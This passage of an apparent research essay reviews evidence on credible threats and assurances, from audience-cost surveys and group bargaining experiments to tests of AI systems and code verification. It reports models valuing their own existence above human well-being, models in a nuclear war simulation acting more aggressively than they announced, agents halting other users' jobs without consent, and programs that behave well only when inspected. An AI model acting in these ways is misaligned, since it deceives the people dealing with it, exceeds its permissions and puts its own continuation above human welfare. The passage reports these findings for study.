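That dislike doesn't seem to depend on living in a democracy. Smetana (2025), in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, found that Russians also disapproved of empty threats, and that the effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters. But a dictator probably never had the opponents' approval, and can ignore their anger more safely than the anger of people who keep the regime in power. Citizens of democracies and dictatorships may therefore feel much the same about empty threats and differ mainly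 in what they can do about them.

### Does the other side notice?

A penalty at home helps in bargaining only if the other side knows about it. In the earlier example, a leader's public pledge makes backing down worth 25 units, less than the 30 that war is worth. If the leader has pledged to accept at least half of 100 units, a rival who knows about the penalty accepts an even split, because demanding 65 would start a war worth only 30 to the rival too. A rival who doesn't know about the penalty expects the leader to back down and demands 65, which leads to war.

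Both sides then end up with 30. Without any penalty, the leader would have given in and kept 35, and the rival would have had 65. Internal checks that outsiders overlook are therefore worse for both sides than no checks, because they bind a plural civilization without persuading anyone.

Real leaders do overlook audience costs. In theory, President Kennedy's televised speech about the blockade of Cuba in 1962 should have shown the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Kennedy could not easily retreat. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites historical work suggesting that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously.

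They then tested the point in a preregistered experiment on 1,404 Americans. In the scenario, set in 2035, Country A wants the United States to give up a military base in a neighboring country. Its leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force, and does nothing in either case. About half the respondents read that Country A was a democracy, and the rest that it was a dictatorship. All of them then guessed whether Country A's people approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

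The share who expected approval was 28.6 points lower after an empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points for the democracy and 30.0 for the dictatorship, a difference that could be due to chance. Before respondents learned how the crisis ended, Takei and colleagues also asked them how likely Country A was to attack. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship, again with no clear difference.

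So people facing a threat can recognize that the opposing leader has something to lose at home, but they don't give democracies extra credit for it. This finding calls for caution because the survey asked directly about Country A's public, which a busy leader might never consider. The survey also described every autocracy as a dictatorship, so it could not show whether people would distinguish a lone ruler from a council that can dismiss its leader, as Weeks's account suggests they should.

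The respondents may also have been projecting. Americans disapprove of foreign leaders who back down, according to Duck of Minerva, so they could guess how Country A's people felt from their own reaction. An alien observer couldn't guess this way if it had never had a public, or if its public cared about other things.

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, a 2021 study by Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, is less encouraging for a plural civilization. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of each case at once to measure how much each affects people's judgments. People compared countries in a dispute and judged which was more likely to stand firm. They relied heavily on military strength, the stakes, signals and past behavior, and they saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. Takei and colleagues note that the results from the American public largely held among members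 of Israel's parliament.

One of the two studies finds that democracy makes a threat less credible, and the other finds that it makes no difference. By analogy, a plural civilization that makes a threat might have to overcome a presumption that it is soft, perhaps by displaying its strength or showing how much it cares about what is at stake. The same presumption could help when it promises peace, since a power that seems reluctant to fight is probably easier to believe when it says it won't.

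A display of determination can also fail to change observers' minds. Takei and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kai Quek in which more determined players were more likely to pay a cost to show their determination, but the players watching did not change their estimates of it. That fits poorly with Sechser's finding that threats backed by military preparations succeeded far more often. One possible reason for the difference is that moving troops makes an attack easier as well as showing that the sender is serious.

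### What makes an assurance believable?

Pauly's assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat credible undermine the accompanying promise of restraint, also appears in an experiment. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. In an invented crisis set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku Islands. China's leader speaks of peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, which experts in the story explain as provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

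Respondents acted as policy advisers. The experiment randomly varied two details. One was whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region. The other was whether China, after an earlier deal with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands, had kept to it for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the average effect of each detail. Belief is measured on a five-point scale and willingness to resist on a four-point scale.

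| | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Military superiority made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by nearly twice as much as superiority lowered it, without weakening the threat. Cebul and colleagues calculate that such a record made people about 13 percent less willing to resist, and they found no sign that it worked less well for a stronger China. These effects are modest, and China's record explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how much people believed its assurance.

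Greater power still made Americans more willing to give in, because it helped the credibility of China's threat more than it hurt the credibility of its assurance. Cebul and colleagues warn that this effect could reverse. Their typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could make the threat much more convincing. If everyone already believes a challenger's threats, more power adds little to their credibility and still makes its assurances less credible. A unified AI or a plural civilization that had far outgrown its neighbors would be in that position.

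A good record would help either the AI or the civilization, but they might not keep it equally well. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and bound Germany with a series of treaties. This reassured Germany's neighbors and delayed an alliance between Russia and France, but his successors undid the work. Libya's leader, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear program after 2003 with assurances from the United States that it would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened against his regime.

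Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that a reputation is more likely to attach to a leader personally when that leader has unusual influence over policy. A unified AI that never left office could in principle keep one record for as long as it lasted, while a plural civilization might have to rebuild part of its record with each change of government. But Miller and colleagues' objection applies here, because an AI that can rewrite itself gives others less reason to trust its past behavior.

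The experiment did not vary China's form of government, and Cebul and colleagues leave the effect of regime type on assurances to later research. The experimental evidence that internal checks make assurances credible is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they make threats credible. The closest evidence on assurances is the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, which appeared in 2014 but not in 2021.

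### Do groups bargain differently from individuals?

People answered these surveys individually, but a plural civilization would often decide as a group. Psychologists have compared individual and group decisions by having people play the Prisoner's Dilemma either one against one or group against group.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups with individuals in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. Groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were, a pattern psychologists call the *discontinuity effect*. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (2025) still calls the effect robust.

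Wildschut and colleagues attribute the effect to greater fear and greed between groups. Groups expect worse treatment from each other than individuals do, and they are more willing to exploit an opponent who trusts them. The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier gives players reason for both fear and greed, since a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1, and one who defects against a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2.

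Two civilizations could easily face the circumstances that widened the gap between groups and individuals. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, similarly found that groups competed more as the players' interests diverged, while individuals did not. The gap was also larger when group members decided jointly instead of separately. It was larger, too, when the players could talk freely to the other side, presumably because talking builds more trust between two people than between two groups. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent answer each move in kind, which suggests that a neighbor could restrain a competitive group by reciprocating reliably.

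Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, found evidence that being in a group and facing a group each make people compete, with stronger evidence for being in a group. If this carried over to civilizations, a plural civilization would be more competitive than a unified AI when the two met, and two plural civilizations would have the hardest time trusting each other. Among states, however, Poznansky and Scroggs found that pairs of democracies were less likely to coerce each other. Shared institutions and long acquaintance may explain the difference, but civilizations meeting for the first time would have neither.

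*Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* (2023) gives two reasons why people in groups are reluctant to cooperate with outsiders. Helping an outsider uses resources that could have gone to members. Laws, punishment by peers and other institutions that protect people from cheats also usually work much better against insiders than against outsiders. Both reasons would apply fully to a civilization dealing with strangers whom no shared court could punish.

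*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) finds that making negotiators answer to their group widens the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals, because accountability pushes people to favor their own side. This is similar to Schelling's idea that a negotiator gains from having constituents to satisfy, but accountability also makes it harder for the two sides to cooperate. Accountability is weaker than a group's power to reject a deal, so the result does not directly test the two-level models.

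These experiments are weak evidence that pluralism makes a civilization aggressive, because the groups are usually small and their members want much the same thing. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, for example, McGlynn and Harding (2009) had 487 students play as individuals or in groups of two to eight, and again found more cooperation between individuals. Such a group resembles a single faction more than a society whose factions can block one another. A civilization might behave quite differently if some of its members would lose heavily from a war and could veto it.

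A lone student is an even worse stand-in for a unified AI. People playing alone may cooperate because they would feel guilty about cheating someone or want to be fair. An AI with neither motive would gain nothing from being a single player.

### From survey panels to civilizations

Participants in these studies differ from the people who decide on war. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that political elites are more patient than ordinary citizens and better at seeing a dispute from the opponent's side. They expect elites to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly. They got similar results from the respondents who most resembled elites.

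However, Takei and colleagues cite research showing that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A survey respondent who has just read one clear paragraph about a threat may therefore pay more attention to it than a head of government who has long held opinions about the country that made it.

Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. Respondents lose nothing by advising that the Diaoyu Islands be conceded, and they won't have to fight if they advise defending them at any cost. Respondents who say that a president deserves disapproval also don't have to weigh the broken pledge against taxes, jobs and other issues that decide an election, so a loss of 22 points in a survey could mean a loss of very few votes.

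Most of the respondents were also American, and some samples were unrepresentative even of Americans. In Levy and colleagues' study, 86 percent of respondents were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. Some evidence does come from other countries, including Smetana's Russian study, a pilot that Takei and colleagues ran in South Korea, and evidence of the discontinuity effect in Japan.

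All of these people nonetheless share a psychology that evolved in small groups on one planet. They know what it is like to be embarrassed by a leader, to admire someone who keeps their word, and to distrust a rival group. An outside civilization might share none of those reactions. It could still learn to predict them by studying human history, but it would have to discover that a plural civilization gets angry at a broken promise, which a human observer would assume.

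## Tests of present AI systems: coherence, commitment and teams

Researchers can test a present-day AI system thousands of times to see how it treats a rival and whether it keeps its word. Nearly all the recent tests use language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. None of these models has a single fixed goal or controls a civilization, and they may have picked up human habits that a unified AI would lack. Testing them is still the best available check on some assumptions about a unified AI, such as that its goals are stable and its copies act as one.

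### Consistent choices and inconsistent mistakes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the two outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one over the other.

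A model's preferences form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models tested produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triples.

Consistent preferences need not be harmless. Some models valued their own existence above human well-being. Consistent preferences are also not necessarily stable, at least while someone else can edit them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to reflect the values of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions.

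Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers vary. Incoherence is measured here as the share of total error that comes from variance.

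Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. The first model resembles an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal, and the second resembles a faulty machine.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

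| | Mazeika and colleagues | Hägele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of coherence | Choices fit a single ranking of outcomes | Errors go the same way each time |
| Typical task | Pick option A or B | Reason at length or take many actions |
| Larger models | Fewer cycles | More coherent on easy questions, with a noisy trend the other way on the hardest |

The two results are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically when trying to bring one about. A negotiation between civilizations would be more like the long tasks, so knowing a unified AI's goal may not be enough to predict what it would do.

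However, the second measure can rise while a model becomes more predictable. If bias² falls from 12 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 25 to 75 percent, even though the answers scatter less. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers reduces incoherence, so a unified AI could poll many copies of itself before doing anything irreversible.

### Reading code and deflecting threats

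In the theory of program games, players gain by reading each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read such code in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

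That accuracy would be too low for a treaty that depended on many programs. If mistakes were independent, a reader who is right 88 percent of the time would judge all ten programs in a set correctly only 28 percent of the time. The models also did worse on programs that make random choices. Some programs that theorists recommend, including those that simulate their opponents, make random choices.

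Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's new program during play. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on simple programs that repay cooperation with cooperation. The programs read their opponents' code much more in the first stage than afterwards. Although the agents could read each other's code throughout, they came to rely on their shared history, which two civilizations would lack at first contact.

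Surrogate goals require an AI to respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues built 101 scenarios to test this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). In their standard example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against the user's business. The surrogate threat is to burn $100, which costs the rival the same but does the user no harm.

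The agent has to respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way. If it gave in to 60 percent of threats about advertisements but only 30 percent of threats to burn money, the rival would succeed twice as often with the harmful threat, the one about advertisements, and would keep using it.

Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked worst. Training GPT-3.5 to respond alike to surrogate and ordinary threats worked much better. So did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version with no record of the first two steps. The record is withheld because a model might be less likely to give in if its input showed that nobody would get hurt. The fourth method was the same procedure with special training for the rewriting step.

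The three-step methods also changed the models' other behavior least. Because the procedure is ordinary code wrapped around the model, a suspicious rival could read it more easily than the model itself, but the owner could also easily remove it. The experiments measured how the agent responds, not whether a rival would believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

Present models might also rule out such arrangements by mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk set out tests for this in April 2026. One tests whether a model recommends an irreversible demand without considering safer options, and another whether it commits before gathering relevant information when it has time to gather it. DiGiovanni discusses which of these mistakes are clear enough to count as failures in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026). The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief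 report on the first such tests.

The Center's informal impression is that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. The theory is obscure, and newer models might soon master it. The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how far the results will apply to future systems.

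### Threats and broken announcements in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in command of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, six between each pair and one by each model against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose their real one, which could be different. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

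In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or displays. The table shows how often each model escalated further, as a share of its 14 appearances. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
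| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's 14 percent represents two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser choice into all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately once.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was most reliable at the low end of the scale, where least was at stake. There its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but in the middle range they were more aggressive than announced 70 percent of the time.

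GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it played with restraint for most of the 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the last. To an opponent, this looks like a change in the player's type, although the model was the same throughout. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

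Threats seldom worked. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

Payne concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but with only one game per pairing, the results are weak evidence for or against this. Mutual credibility was high when Claude played itself, and both sides used nuclear weapons by turn 4. It was also high when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that game reached nuclear use on turn 6 and continued until turn 40. Mutual credibility was lowest when Gemini played itself, and that game reached nuclear use on turn 1.

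The setup also encouraged dramatic behavior. Payne's prompts gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. No real people could die, and models trained on human stories may have acted as leaders in those stories do. The games are less useful for estimating how often a future AI would go to war than for showing that an AI's good record in calm conditions may not predict its conduct in a crisis.

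### Many copies of one model

A unified AI would need a vast number of copies to run a civilization, and an outsider that had inspected one copy might expect the rest to behave the same way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, using five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

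In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 on average. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

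Teams of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed in a second task, a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not reliably better or worse at working in teams.

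Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent concentrated on its own part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix the problem. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news task much less well.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This arrangement resembles giving one body in a civilization control over irreversible commitments, and it carries the same risk that whoever holds the authority will be captured.

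An outsider who had carefully verified one Mythos Preview agent would have badly misjudged nine of them working together on the sepsis program. A unified AI could design its organization better than these simple teams, but an outsider would still have to inspect that organization as well as the AI itself.

Copies can also fail by behaving too much alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes agents that received the same traffic warning and reacted the same way, which slowed them all down. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average times below 60 minutes, and no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that together could complete eight jobs. Groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different random number than when all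 nine received the same one.

Similarity helps in program games, but it could be a weakness within one civilization, since a rival that learned to mislead one copy might mislead them all at once.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each

The teams in those studies shared a goal, as a unified AI's copies would. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to a plural civilization by giving each user a separate agent, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user. The tests used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every setting included all five.

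In three of the four settings, the agents shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, or a clinic's calendar. The figures below for the first two are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic figures are percentages of urgent patients booked, counting a booking only if the patient who lost a slot got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
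|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 30 | 32 / 12 |
| Code queue | 92 / 81 | 93 / 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 / 71 | 74 / 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Teams sharing a computing budget did worse as they grew, partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, roughly four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually produced better group totals, so respecting other users' jobs reduced the group's results to some extent.

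The personal assistants often committed too early. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but the message had reached its working memory before it acted in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues tried blocking any order until the agent had read its messages. Of the Opus 5 trials that had previously failed, 73 percent succeeded with the block, compared with 46 percent when rerun without it. The block is a small-scale version of the forced delay proposed for commitment races, and it worked because the platform could impose it on every agent.

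How well other fixes worked depended on the setting. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team to 95 percent, above its coordinator's 84 percent. Separate agents could therefore do better than a coordinator, but they needed good procedures.

The comparison favors a single decision-maker that faithfully serves everyone. This coordinator is closer to Critch and Russell's machine, which carries out one policy for many groups, than to a misaligned AI, which would coordinate well but for its own purposes. The agents also had no formal votes or vetoes and faced no outside rival, so the experiment shows how much poor coordination harms a group, but not whether it would weaken the group's threats or promises.

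### Proving what code will do

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source code libraries. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden bugs in software"), reports that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not fail under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found bugs, it repaired the code and proved the new version safe. One bug appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 megabytes of data, which ordinary tests had never tried.

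A proof covers every case within its assumptions, not only the cases that someone tries in a test. Proofs could therefore catch a program that behaves well only when its inputs suggest an inspection.

An outsider wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, either. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to read, but a small program can check each step. Programmers have written this checker in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others, and two civilizations could each write their own.

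They would still have to agree on what to prove. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz points out that someone must first specify how software should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything. Anthropic's experiments with 21 known bugs show how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that one method, in which Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal proofs, found all 21 when researchers supplied the rule that the software had broken, but only 8 when the model had to work out the rule itself. A commitment such as "this civilization will not exploit its neighbor" is harder to state precisely than a software rule such as "this program never writes outside its own memory."

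The machine must also run the code that the proof describes. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic, in a separate round of testing, found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips. The flaw could have let the chip's root of trust, which all its other security checks depend on, run unverified software. A similar flaw could make a valid proof worthless as a commitment between civilizations.

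It is harder to prove how a trained network will behave than to prove how hand-written code will. A programmer who wants a weapon to fire only after an attack writes that rule into the code, and a proof can follow the rule through every branch. A network's behavior comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted in training, and no particular line contains the rule. Someone could prove that the software multiplying those numbers never crashes, but the same proof would hold for a peaceful network and an aggressive one. To prove that a network never orders an unprovoked attack, they would need to define "attack" and "unprovoked" exactly in terms of its inputs and outputs, then show that no possible input would make it order one.

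The October proofs were much narrower, covering only programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors, in a simulated operating system. But AI is very quickly getting better at analyzing code. In another of Anthropic's tests with the 21 bugs, where the models were not told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A future AI could probably verify far larger programs, but greater skill alone would not settle what counts as exploitation or reveal a machine its owner had hidden.

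Either civilization could avoid part of the problem by placing a small, proven program between its AI and its weapons. The program would block any order to fire unless certain conditions held, and outsiders could check it without understanding the AI. As with Patell and Guest's active shields, outsiders would still have to trust the sensors that report an attack, and the program would restrain only the weapons fitted with it.
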